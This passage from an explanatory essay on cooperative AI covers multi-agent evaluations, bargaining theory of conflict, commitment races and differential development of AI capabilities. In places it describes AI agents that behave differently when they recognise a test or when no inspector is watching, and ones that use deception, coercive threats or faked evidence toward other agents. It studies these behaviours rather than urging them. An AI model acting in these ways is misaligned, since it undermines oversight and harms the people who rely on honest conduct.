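Smith and colleagues therefore separate the other agents from the environment and vary both. Their tests run on Concordia, a platform where language-model agents describe in words what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. A "substrate" is the setting without the players. It defines the possible situations, what each player can observe and do, and how actions change the situation. A scenario adds co-players that follow a strategy written by the designers, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate.

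Each scenario also has one of two modes. In a visitor scenario, the tested agent joins a majority of background players. If that majority cooperates, the agent has to work out its conventions and follow them. In a resident scenario, copies of the tested agent form the majority, with background players as the minority. If the minority does not cooperate, the scenario tests whether it can disrupt cooperation among the copies.

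Smith and colleagues took this design from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a strategy can survive when a few players using a different strategy arrive. They want an agent's cooperation to resist uncooperative newcomers, stay stable where it can, and change only for something better. An agent that always gave way would do badly by this standard, as would one that always insisted on its own customs.

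The protocol scores agents by the share of players who cooperate. According to the appendix, however, the contest used a language model to turn the outcome of each scenario into a score for every player, then ranked agents by their own returns. The two methods agree only if cooperating is the best way for an agent to do well for itself. The designers tried to ensure this, but where they failed, the second method would reward free riding.

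### The 2024 contest

The first large trial of the protocol was a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams could change only the scaffolding around it. Differences between agents therefore could not come from a stronger model, which helps to separate cooperation from general capability. The separation is incomplete, because scaffolding that improves memory or arithmetic also helps with tasks that don't involve cooperation.

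There were five environments. Before the contest began, the designers tagged each one with the abilities they thought it would require.

| Environment | Situation | Abilities tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Stag Hunt and Chicken | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and a pub may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
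| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour dispute | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn a wage | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | Two villages threatened by raiders try to form an alliance | Persuasion, negotiation |

The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Averages varied widely between scenarios and reached nearly 0.9 in one. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and most did about as well or worse. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, coordination, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tested the abilities it was meant to.

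They also fitted a statistical model to estimate each agent's profile of abilities. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the designers had given every environment except haggling the persuasion tag, so it is hard to tell persuasive skill from whatever else makes haggling different. The model also kept only the tags that went with lower scores, and for some agents its predictions were worse than guessing their average. This kind of profile also doesn't show whether the abilities rise and fall together, as they should if they belong to one general ability.

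The winning agent was designed to look for common ground with the others while still accounting for its own expected profit. This fits the idea that an agent can be good at cooperating without being selfless. One entry is weak evidence, though, and another of the best agents simply tried to avoid losses.

The contest's results are weakest on what it was meant to test, which is how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation, probably because the teams had adapted them to the practice scenarios. The 14 final scenarios were also not very new, since they used the same five environments with changes to the time, place, number of players and co-players. Doing well in another village market shows less generality than being able to go from haggling to an unfamiliar kind of dispute. A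 few teams also designed their agents for the format of the test. One agent, which finished in the bottom half, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, which could help in resident scenarios but hardly anywhere else.

Some failures had little to do with cooperation. The language model sometimes produced irrelevant text, and teams complained that their agents said one thing and did another. Because the model was small and dates from 2024, the scores are a poor guide to how well agents can cooperate in 2026.

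The labour dispute shows what can go wrong when designers label strategies as cooperative in advance. If enough workers strike, they can force their boss to pay higher wages. The description of the environment says this benefits "all", which evidently doesn't include the boss. Most people would accept that workers who strike together are cooperating, but an agent that tried to find a settlement acceptable to both workers and boss might score badly, even if its settlement produced the larger joint gain.

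### Good at cooperating with whom?

A more basic objection is that social ability depends on which other agents are present. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo start from a definition much like the one behind Concordia, and conclude that social intelligence is a "relative" property, which has no definite value until someone specifies the other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, had argued that an agent that does well among bacteria or sea sponges has not shown what anyone would call social intelligence.

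The 2014 paper distinguishes two kinds of social intelligence. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform as well as possible when other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is the same ability when they share the same rewards. Both depend on results, so a generous, outgoing agent that performs poorly does not qualify. The cooperative kind is narrower than what Dafoe and colleagues mean by cooperative intelligence. It covers a football team whose players all receive the same reward, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Anna and Ben neither share one reward nor compete for a fixed one.

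Shared rewards do not guarantee that a test is social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents who each receive the average of their two results but work in separate mazes, so neither can affect what the other does. A test of social ability must therefore meet further conditions. For example, changing an agent's partners must change both what the agent does and the reward it receives.

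The usual reply to the objection is to average over many partners. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose a formula that takes a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards with every possible line-up of co-players, in every role and every environment. This produces a single number, but someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, Trigger earns 7.5 with another Trigger player and 4 with a constant defector, while constant defection earns 7 with a Trigger player and 5 with another constant defector. The table gives each strategy's average for two different mixtures of these partners. It also includes an agent that can tell in advance which kind of partner it faces and chooses the better of the two strategies.

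| Agent tested | 80% of partners play Trigger | 50% of partners play Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 6.8 | 5.75 |
| Always defect | 6.6 | 6 |
| Recognises its partner | 7 | 6.25 |

Trigger beats constant defection with the first mixture and loses to it with the second, so neither is always better. The agent that recognises its partner comes first with both mixtures, and would with any other mixture of the same two partners. This is the best case for a general ability, because when one agent beats another with almost every plausible mixture of partners, their ranking hardly depends on the choice of weights.

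The contest gives some idea of how much an agent's results depend on its partners. After the first round, the five leading agents and the baseline played against each other. MegaMind, an agent that picked a personality to suit each situation, had led the first round but came last among the six in the main rating, below the baseline. Three other ranking methods put it fourth. The eventual winner had been fourth in the first round. All four methods agreed on the top three finalists, so the results were not arbitrary, but six agents running on one language model are a very small sample of possible partners.

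A less arbitrary way to choose test partners would be to select them by performance. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss one such proposal, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with randomly generated agents, most of them very simple, that interact in random environments. Agents that receive low rewards are more likely to be replaced, and over many generations the population becomes more demanding. The test partners then come from this population. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call the process "apparently intractable" and suggest using existing AI programs as an approximation. The process also selects agents for high rewards, which they might get by exploiting each other.

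Adding agents to a test may make it harder even if they are not demanding partners. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues placed six simple programs, three of them reinforcement learners, in worlds of nine cells to collect rewards. Alone, each learner came close to the score of a program that just followed the source of the rewards, a little above 0.5. With all six in the same world, the learners did no better than a program that moved at random. Some fall was inevitable because they now had to share the rewards, but strong rivals were not the main cause. When only the three learners and the random program remained, the learners still scored below 0.02. Each additional agent, even one that moved at random, had multiplied the number of situations the learners had to keep track of. A low score among other agents can therefore mean that an agent is bad at dealing with others, or only that it cannot handle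 the number of situations they create.

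## The view that capable AI systems will cooperate well without special effort

If agents do badly around others mainly because they cannot keep track of them all, greater general capability might solve the problem without specific work on cooperation. Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for a strong version of this idea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) According to the hypothesis, sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. Even if this is true, people would not necessarily share in the gains.

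A contributor to the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that intelligent enough agents will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome any obstacles to it. Few people would deny that such agents would notice the gain, but whether they could overcome every obstacle depends on what the obstacles are. An influential account of these obstacles comes from the study of war.

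### Why rational states might fight

War is costly, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both be better off agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) uses a simple model to examine why states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose North and South dispute something worth 100, which they can divide in any way. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 10 from the fighting. Both know that North would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to North and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to South. Any split that gives North more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than war. This bargaining range is 20 wide, which equals their combined losses from the fighting.

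Suppose North puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while South thinks the chances are even. North expects 70 from a war and won't accept less. South expects 40, so it will let North have at most 60, and they fight. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.3, so before subtracting the losses from fighting, they expect a total of 30 more than there is to win. That is more than the 20 they would save by not fighting. If each lost 20 by fighting instead of 10, North would settle for 60 and South would concede up to 70, so they could make a deal despite their disagreement.

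Fearon argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something the other does not. If they pooled their information, they would agree on a single probability and the bargaining range would reappear. An explanation of war must therefore include whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

Japan and Russia were in this position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own largely untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have lost much of its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

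States can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose both put North's chance of winning at 0.6, but North doesn't know what a war would cost South. North sees a 60% chance that the cost is 30 and a 40% chance that it is 10. North can make one final demand. South will accept a demand of 70 in either case, but a demand of 90 only if its cost is 30. The larger demand brings North 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, rather than 70, so North makes it and takes a 40% risk of war. North could ask South about its costs, but South would say 10 in either case.

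Even without secrets, the two may be unable to rely on each other's promises. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. North's chance of winning is 0.3 this year but will be 0.9 next year. If South attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, a war next year will be worth nothing to it (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so North will be able to demand everything. Even if North hands over all of this year's prize, South gets only 100, so it attacks. Both would prefer a treaty that gave South 70 a year, because South would get 140 and North would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But South can't rely on such a treaty, because North would have no reason to honour it next year.

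Repeated dealings made cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may not help when each side gains a lot by striking first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can plan to punish a betrayal in the next round, because the victim would be dead.

Fearon gives less weight to disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, because the parties could pay compensation or, like the two heirs, draw lots. This leaves private information and the inability to commit as his main explanations. If machines could remove both, the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis would look very plausible.

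### Reading code, making promises and merging

Software has an advantage over states and people here, because one program can read another. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines that players submit programs to choose their moves, and that each program can read the other's text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anna and Ben could both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Anna's program defects and he gets at most 2. Neither player gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court enforces their deal.

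This program is fragile. If Ben's version does the same thing but contains an extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) suggests a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs can cooperate without matching word for word, and the small chance of cooperating outright stops them from simulating each other forever.

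A harder problem is that, although program equilibrium lets the players trust each other, they still have to agree on one of many possible deals. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by their choice of moves, including random ones, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 2. Anna could submit a program that requires Ben always to cooperate while she defects a quarter of the time. She would get 3.25 on average and he would get 2.5, which is still better for him than mutual defection. But if Ben has submitted the program for equal terms, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 2.

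AI systems might also stop being separate parties. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, begins with companies, which have to haggle and enforce contracts when they trade. Merging avoids some of this work but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company serves its interests. Two AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (scores for how much each of them values every outcome) and handing over everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

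The two AIs would still have to agree on the weights, which determine how much the new AI serves each of them. If North and South were AIs, they would bargain over the weights instead of the territory, and each would still have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

Sceptics in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* also doubt that such methods suit the AI systems developers build, which may have no explicit utility function to average. The sceptic who opened the discussion compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. One reply is that AIs don't need explicit utility functions to negotiate a compromise and build a successor that pursues it. That reply is reasonable, but the AIs would still need a way to check the successor they had built.

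Some people expect similar training to give AIs similar aims, which would lead them to cooperate. One objection is that humans resemble each other even more and often fail to cooperate. Similarity also doesn't remove a conflict if each agent wants resources for itself.

### Which causes of conflict would remain

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton argues that very capable AIs might still end up in conflicts that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Fearon assumes that rational parties will settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton does not, and so adds miscoordination to Fearon's list of causes of conflict. Clifton also considers preferences that make fighting more attractive.

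| Cause of conflict | Would enough capability remove it? |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents will not or cannot share | Yes, if they can prove what they know without making themselves vulnerable |
| Inability to make credible promises | Yes, if others can verify their commitments |
| Miscoordination, including incompatible commitments | No, though conditional commitments can reduce the damage |
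| Preferences that favour conflict | No, because capability does not change what an agent wants |

Clifton believes that the full version of the list covers every reason why agents that maximise expected utility would fight, apart from a few implausible cases. Language-model agents often don't maximise expected utility, so they may also fight because of mistakes, which greater capability should help reduce.

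The optimists have a better answer for private information than for the other causes. When agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest have a reason to do so, because weaker opponents will then give in. The next strongest then have a reason to do the same, because others would otherwise think them weaker than they are. This continues until agents who stay silent are assumed to be weak and little information about strength remains private.

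The argument fails when proof of strength also reveals a weakness or a secret, as Japan's war plan would have done. Agents might then share information only with a party that has committed not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the theory of program equilibrium to cover this arrangement. For example, two AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the AIs need to reach a deal. If agents can disclose information conditionally and make binding commitments, there is always an efficient equilibrium.

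But AIs might not have these abilities when they need them. Designing a successor that others can inspect could take a long time, and an AI that did this might fall behind a rival that spent the time gaining power. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent.

Some obstacles to disclosure might never go away. An advanced AI's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that another AI could learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. The other AI would also have to verify that the information was real, because a copy handed over for inspection is useless as evidence if it could be a fake.

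Some steps towards perfect commitment could make conflict more likely. If threats become more credible, agents may make more of them and have to carry some out. Clifton says that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AIs, supports this concern. Two moderately capable AIs might therefore be more dangerous than either two highly capable ones or two that cannot commit at all.

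### Committing too early

Miscoordination seems a minor problem in the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states could fail to reach the better equilibrium if coordination were their only difficulty, since they could talk. In Chicken, however, each driver prefers a different equilibrium, and the first to lock the steering gets the one they prefer. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible, before they learn what others have committed to.

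*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each AI finds out too late that the other has done the same.

This can happen even when both AIs are rational. Suppose two modest AIs would get 50 each, an AI that demands 60 from a modest one would get it and leave the other with 40, and two AIs that both demand 60 would fight and end up with 20 each on average. If an AI thinks the other will be modest with probability *p*, it expects 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from demanding 60 and 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from being modest. Demanding 60 is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds. If both AIs are that confident, both demand 60 and they fight, even though they correctly judged each other's strength and what the other would lose by fighting,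 and kept their commitments.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may fail to choose better commitments even if they foresee this problem. An agent has to weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the risk that someone else commits first, so it may commit before it is wise enough to do it well. Even agents that only want to resist bullying can make commitments that lead to conflict. For example, two AIs might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, then discover years later that their standards of fairness differ slightly.

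An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other AI's demand turns out to be incompatible. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other AI could exploit this promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

The Center places more hope in "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One way is to keep the demands the same but make failure less harmful. For example, a developer could build an AI that takes a threat to do something harmless as seriously as a threat against what its users really value. An opponent would get just as much leverage from the harmless threat, and carrying it out would do much less damage.

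The Center expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, so its disagreement with the optimists is partly one of degree. It still thinks special effort is needed, because people or AIs could rule the methods out by mistake. For example, developers might strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, for good safety reasons. If a war then killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt the harmless substitute. The Center's researchers also have the informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about these methods, even when given a lot of background material.

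### Preferences that make peace harder

An agent that wanted only to harm another would lose nothing by fighting, so no deal would be preferred by both. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite also narrows the bargaining range. Suppose North and South each judge an outcome by their own payoff minus the other's. With the original numbers, a war leaves North ahead by 50 − 30 = 20 on average. A split in which North gets *x* leaves it ahead by 2*x* − 100, so North needs at least 60. By the same calculation, South will concede at most 60. The bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to the single point 60, and even a slight disagreement about the odds could start a war.

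Training could give agents a preference for harming their opponents. If developers select agents for beating their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own reward to reduce an opponent's reward by more. Greater capability would make such an agent better at achieving its goals, including harming its opponent.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis is hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the agents that failed were not capable enough. It is easier to test as a prediction about a trend. Researchers could give agents of increasing general capability the same goals and bargaining problems, without training them to cooperate, and measure how much of the possible joint gain they lose (North and South, for example, lose 20 out of 100 when they fight). If the hypothesis is right, the loss should fall towards zero as capability rises.

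If this view is right, capable agents that can prove facts about themselves and make binding promises will do so without prompting, and losses from bluffing and distrust will nearly disappear. Clifton would expect much the same once agents' abilities to do these things were good enough, so this result alone would not settle the disagreement.

A better test would use situations like Chicken, in which agents have to commit to their demands before they see each other's. The agents should come from different developers, since two copies of one model may settle on an equal split because each expects the other to reason the same way. The hypothesis predicts that highly capable agents will choose compatible demands or agree on a fallback in advance. If Clifton is right, some will still clash, however capable they are.

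The hypothesis is reassuring only if AI systems learn to verify each other's promises before they can do each other serious damage. Researchers could test each new generation of models for both abilities to see which comes first.

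## The view that there are only separate capabilities, to be advanced selectively

The order in which AI systems gain particular abilities matters if they might be able to harm each other before they can verify each other's promises. A single score for cooperative intelligence would hide that order. Some researchers therefore use "cooperative intelligence" as a label for many properties. They want to define and measure each property separately and judge it by its effects. Their approach comes from an older idea about technology in general.

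### Influencing which technologies come first

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, bans probably won't stop its development. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People still have some influence over how fast technologies develop and which come first. Bostrom's policy of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this means promoting vaccines and diagnostic tests and delaying biological weapons. According to *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed a version for intellectual progress in 2012 as a way to reduce the risks of AI.

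Bostrom considers a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. The same can be true of a cooperative skill. Suppose AI agents learn to make binding commitments. In 40 of every 100 dealings, a credible promise rescues a bargain worth a combined 10 to the two parties, and in 20, a credible threat leads to a fight in which they lose a combined 20. The gains and losses each total 400, so they cancel out. If the agents instead learn to make only commitments that take effect when both parties sign, they keep the gains and avoid most of the losses, because few agents would agree to be threatened. A test that counted rescued bargains would give the same score in both cases, so the choice of skill matters more here than the general level of cooperation.

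Dafoe helped to develop both this idea and the proposal for cooperative AI. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored, recommends advancing technologies that make a risky one safer, defend against it or replace it, as low-emission technologies can replace polluting ones. This requires people to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as a way to generate options, which still need a wider assessment. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the approach.

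The effects of a technology can be very hard to foresee. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the 1960s how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks differential technology development works best when a remedy acts directly on a risk, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. A general ability to cooperate would be hard to judge because it would be useful in almost any dealing, good or bad. At least some of the narrower skills within it should be easier to judge.

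### From building skills to choosing among them

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wanted to equip machines with the capabilities they need to cooperate. Leibo, a researcher at DeepMind, had a similar aim. In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, he proposed to identify the capacities and motivations behind human cooperation and "then build them into our AI systems". Three weeks later, in March 2022, Clifton and Martin gave a talk on differential progress in the same series.

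The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made differential progress part of its mission. It wants capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments to advance faster than those that are also useful for deception or disempowering others. This makes a capability's effects part of the definition, so describing a skill is not enough to tell whether it qualifies.

Progress also has to be faster than general improvements in AI would produce. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that more capable systems often score better on particular measures of safety without reducing overall risk. If a new model negotiates better only because it is better at everything, it is probably better at extortion too.

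The Foundation gave especially high priority to two areas in *Research Grants 2025*. The first is cooperative capabilities, where applicants could study which ones are desirable and under what conditions, how training produces them, and whether beneficial ones can develop ahead of the rest. The second is dispositions, such as vengefulness or valuing a particular idea of fairness. Some dispositions can help or harm depending on the situation. For example, an agent that readily punishes others may deter cheating or start a feud.

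The Foundation also gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University a grant to develop ways of measuring AI systems' coercive capabilities, some of which also make promises credible. The project could help to show which skills to hold back, though it makes little sense as an attempt to build better cooperators.

Tilli gives a personal account of this change in *Cooperative AI*. Before her job interview at the Foundation, she collected six descriptions of the field, some about building cooperative machines and others about studying problems of cooperation. When she first read Dafoe and colleagues' list of capabilities, she had just taken a course on AI safety, and most of them sounded dangerous to her because deception, manipulation and extortion require them too. She still thinks they could be dangerous, but says people outside the field are developing them anyway. She therefore thinks the field should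 focus less on advancing these capabilities than on studying them as they emerge and working on differential development.

Her argument is convincing for skills that companies can sell, such as persuasion and negotiation. It is weaker for skills with no obvious market, which might appear much later without the field's help. Studying a capability can also speed up its development, because a good test gives developers something to train for.

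Tilli does not reject the idea of a general ability. Her definition of cooperative intelligence, like Smith and colleagues', covers many environments and partners, and the Foundation still describes its mission as improving cooperative intelligence. Their work is compatible with the stronger view that only separate capabilities exist, but does not depend on it.

In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought applies selective development to AI policy. It proposes tight limits on AI that can automate AI research, and subsidies or prizes for helpful capabilities, such as finding trades and treaties that would benefit all sides. A country could be glad if its rival could also find such deals, but not if its rival were good at making threats. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might be able to retrain a permitted model to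 do prohibited things.

### The case against simple dilemmas

Researchers often test language models with the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is easy to tell which moves are cooperative. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli argues that such results are poor evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. Real negotiations rarely have just two possible moves and a table of payoffs. More complex scenarios are more realistic, but an agent that does badly in one may be bad at reasoning rather than at cooperating.

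Language models are also sensitive to wording. Suppose a model cooperates in a story about two suspects but defects in one about two rival firms, although the payoffs are the same. An experimenter who tested only one story would be wrong about the other. The model's training data probably also includes discussions of the famous dilemmas, so the model may repeat a familiar answer that it would not reach in an unfamiliar situation.

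Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a prisoner's dilemma scenario is very unlike most of the work that agents do. This problem will probably get worse as models become more perceptive. Tilli's warning that agents may cooperate only because they are poor strategists is based on research from 2024, and it is weaker now that agents are better at pursuing goals.

### Five clusters of properties

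Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents that help predict how their interactions will turn out. Her list of 27 properties, grouped in five clusters, is based on a 2025 workshop of experts from universities and industry.

| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Alignment, altruism, preferences about relative position, impartiality, patience |
| Modelling itself and others | Understanding other minds, judging trustworthiness, self-awareness, assumptions about strangers |
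| Communication and commitment | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Norms | Concern for reputation, understanding norms, following norms, punishing violations, setting up institutions |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality, finding equilibria, seeking improvements that harm nobody, judging coalitions, exploitability |

The list includes all four of Dafoe and colleagues' capabilities in some form, but also coerciveness and deception. It mixes capabilities with dispositions, and some entries can be either. For example, an agent may be able to deceive others without tending to do so.

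An agent's patience can determine whether it cooperates. In the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its 60% chance of another round, an agent that values all rounds equally should answer Trigger with Trigger. If it values each round half as much as the one before, Trigger is worth about 4.3 and constant defection about 4.9, so it should defect. The impatient agent need not be less intelligent or more selfish than the patient one.

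In the Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do, so assumptions about strangers matter. Two agents that reason equally well may choose differently with an unknown partner because one thinks strangers are more likely to cooperate. Better reasoning would not remove this difference if neither agent had any evidence about the partner.

To be credible, an agent may need to do something a liar would not. Suppose someone selling a sound boat offers to pay for a year's repairs, and this raises the price by 20. If repairs cost 2 for a sound boat and 30 for a rotten one, an honest seller gains 18 and a dishonest one would lose 10. The offer therefore gives the buyer a good reason to believe the boat is sound.

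Tilli suggests distinguishing agents that follow a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents that follow it without such calculations. For example, two agents that manage fishing boats might both respect a quota while inspectors are watching. If the inspections stop and one of them starts to overfish, it was probably only avoiding punishment.

Some agents look for improvements that harm nobody, while others settle for the first acceptable deal. Suppose a buyer and seller have agreed on a price for a boat, and the seller also owns a mooring that is worth 5 to the seller and 15 to the buyer. Adding the mooring to the deal for another 10 would make each of them 5 better off. An agent that only haggles over the boat would miss this gain, however good a price it got.

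### Linking properties to outcomes

The proposed programme has two parts. The first is to find out how a property affects what happens when agents interact. Tilli cites, for example, an experiment in which language-model agents sustained a shared resource better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The second is to test how far particular agents have each property. Tilli's example is a set of questions that tests how language models reason about decision theory.

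The programme needs both a way to measure properties such as patience and knowledge of how they affect cooperation. Knowing that patience helps to sustain cooperation is of little use to a regulator who cannot measure it, and a patience score means little without that knowledge. With both, a developer might be able to predict a problem before releasing an agent.

Testing one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks for that property, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording or reasoning ability. For instance, they can test patience by offering choices between earlier and later payments in several settings. Such ordinary tasks may also be harder to recognise as tests than a famous dilemma.

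Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. Differential progress requires more than her programme provides, since funders must decide which capabilities are beneficial before they can advance them selectively. However, she thinks the commercial incentives to build agents with some properties may be too strong for regulators to prevent it. The useful question may then be how to reduce the risks from those agents.

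### An open list with overlapping entries

The list may leave out something important. Tilli intends the five clusters to cover what matters, but she does not intend the individual entries to be complete, and she expects researchers to redefine or split some of them. She acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property might make earlier results obsolete. As a safeguard, she suggests checking predictions in whole simulated scenarios. If agents with known properties behave unexpectedly, the list may be missing something.

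Many of the entries also overlap. Being credible depends largely on understanding the other agent, and an agent that assumes strangers are honest may be easy to exploit. Tilli proposes designing tests with these connections in mind, and especially checking whether a low score just reflects poor strategy. The overlaps are consistent with a general ability to cooperate, but they do not prove that one exists. If many agents took the tests and those that did well on one mostly did well on the others, even after researchers had accounted for general capability, it would be harder to maintain that only separate capabilities exist.

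Combinations are a bigger problem for judging each property by its effects. An agent that punishes cheats can protect everyone if it can reliably tell who cheated, but if it is often wrong, it will punish innocent partners and may provoke them to retaliate. The 27 properties form 351 pairs, and if each property were either high or low, there would be more than 134 million possible profiles, too many for researchers to test. Checking predictions in simulations, as Tilli proposes, can reveal some important combinations, but someone first has to guess which ones to try.

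An agent's properties may also vary with its partners, so tests with one group may not predict its behavior with another. Its dispositions may also change with further training. Tilli notes that developers currently train models mainly to be helpful and harmless, so studying them may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. She recommends monitoring how these properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

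Some effects may appear only when many agents interact. In June 2026, the Foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind and other partners. Its four priority areas are realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and oversight of agents in use. Researchers studying agent networks are to look for dangerous properties of whole populations, which tests of individual agents could miss.

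## The view that general intelligence grew out of social life

Some biologists and psychologists argue that monkeys, apes and humans became intelligent mainly because they had to deal with other members of their group. The views described so far instead treat intelligence as something an agent already has and can then use to cooperate. If the social explanation is right, general intelligence developed from social skill, and researchers may be unable to separate the two.

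Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, put forward an early version of this view in 1966. According to an obituary in The Scientist, she proposed that social behaviour mattered as much to the development of primate intelligence as toolmaking and hunting. The lemurs she studied lived in groups much as monkeys do but were less clever with objects, which suggested that social life came first.

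### Humphrey's puzzle

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asks why apes are so intelligent. Apes in laboratories can solve problems that require real reasoning, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months did little but eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that animals don't need, so he concludes that something in their lives must require this intelligence.

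Humphrey doubts that general intelligence grew out of toolmaking. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but nobody can work out in advance which stick will do best or where to put it. The chimpanzees learn by trial and error or by copying others. People in northern Zaire beat termite mounds with sticks, which brings the termites up because it sounds like rain. Someone could have reasoned this out, but Humphrey thinks a lucky discovery is more likely, and everyone since has only had to copy it.

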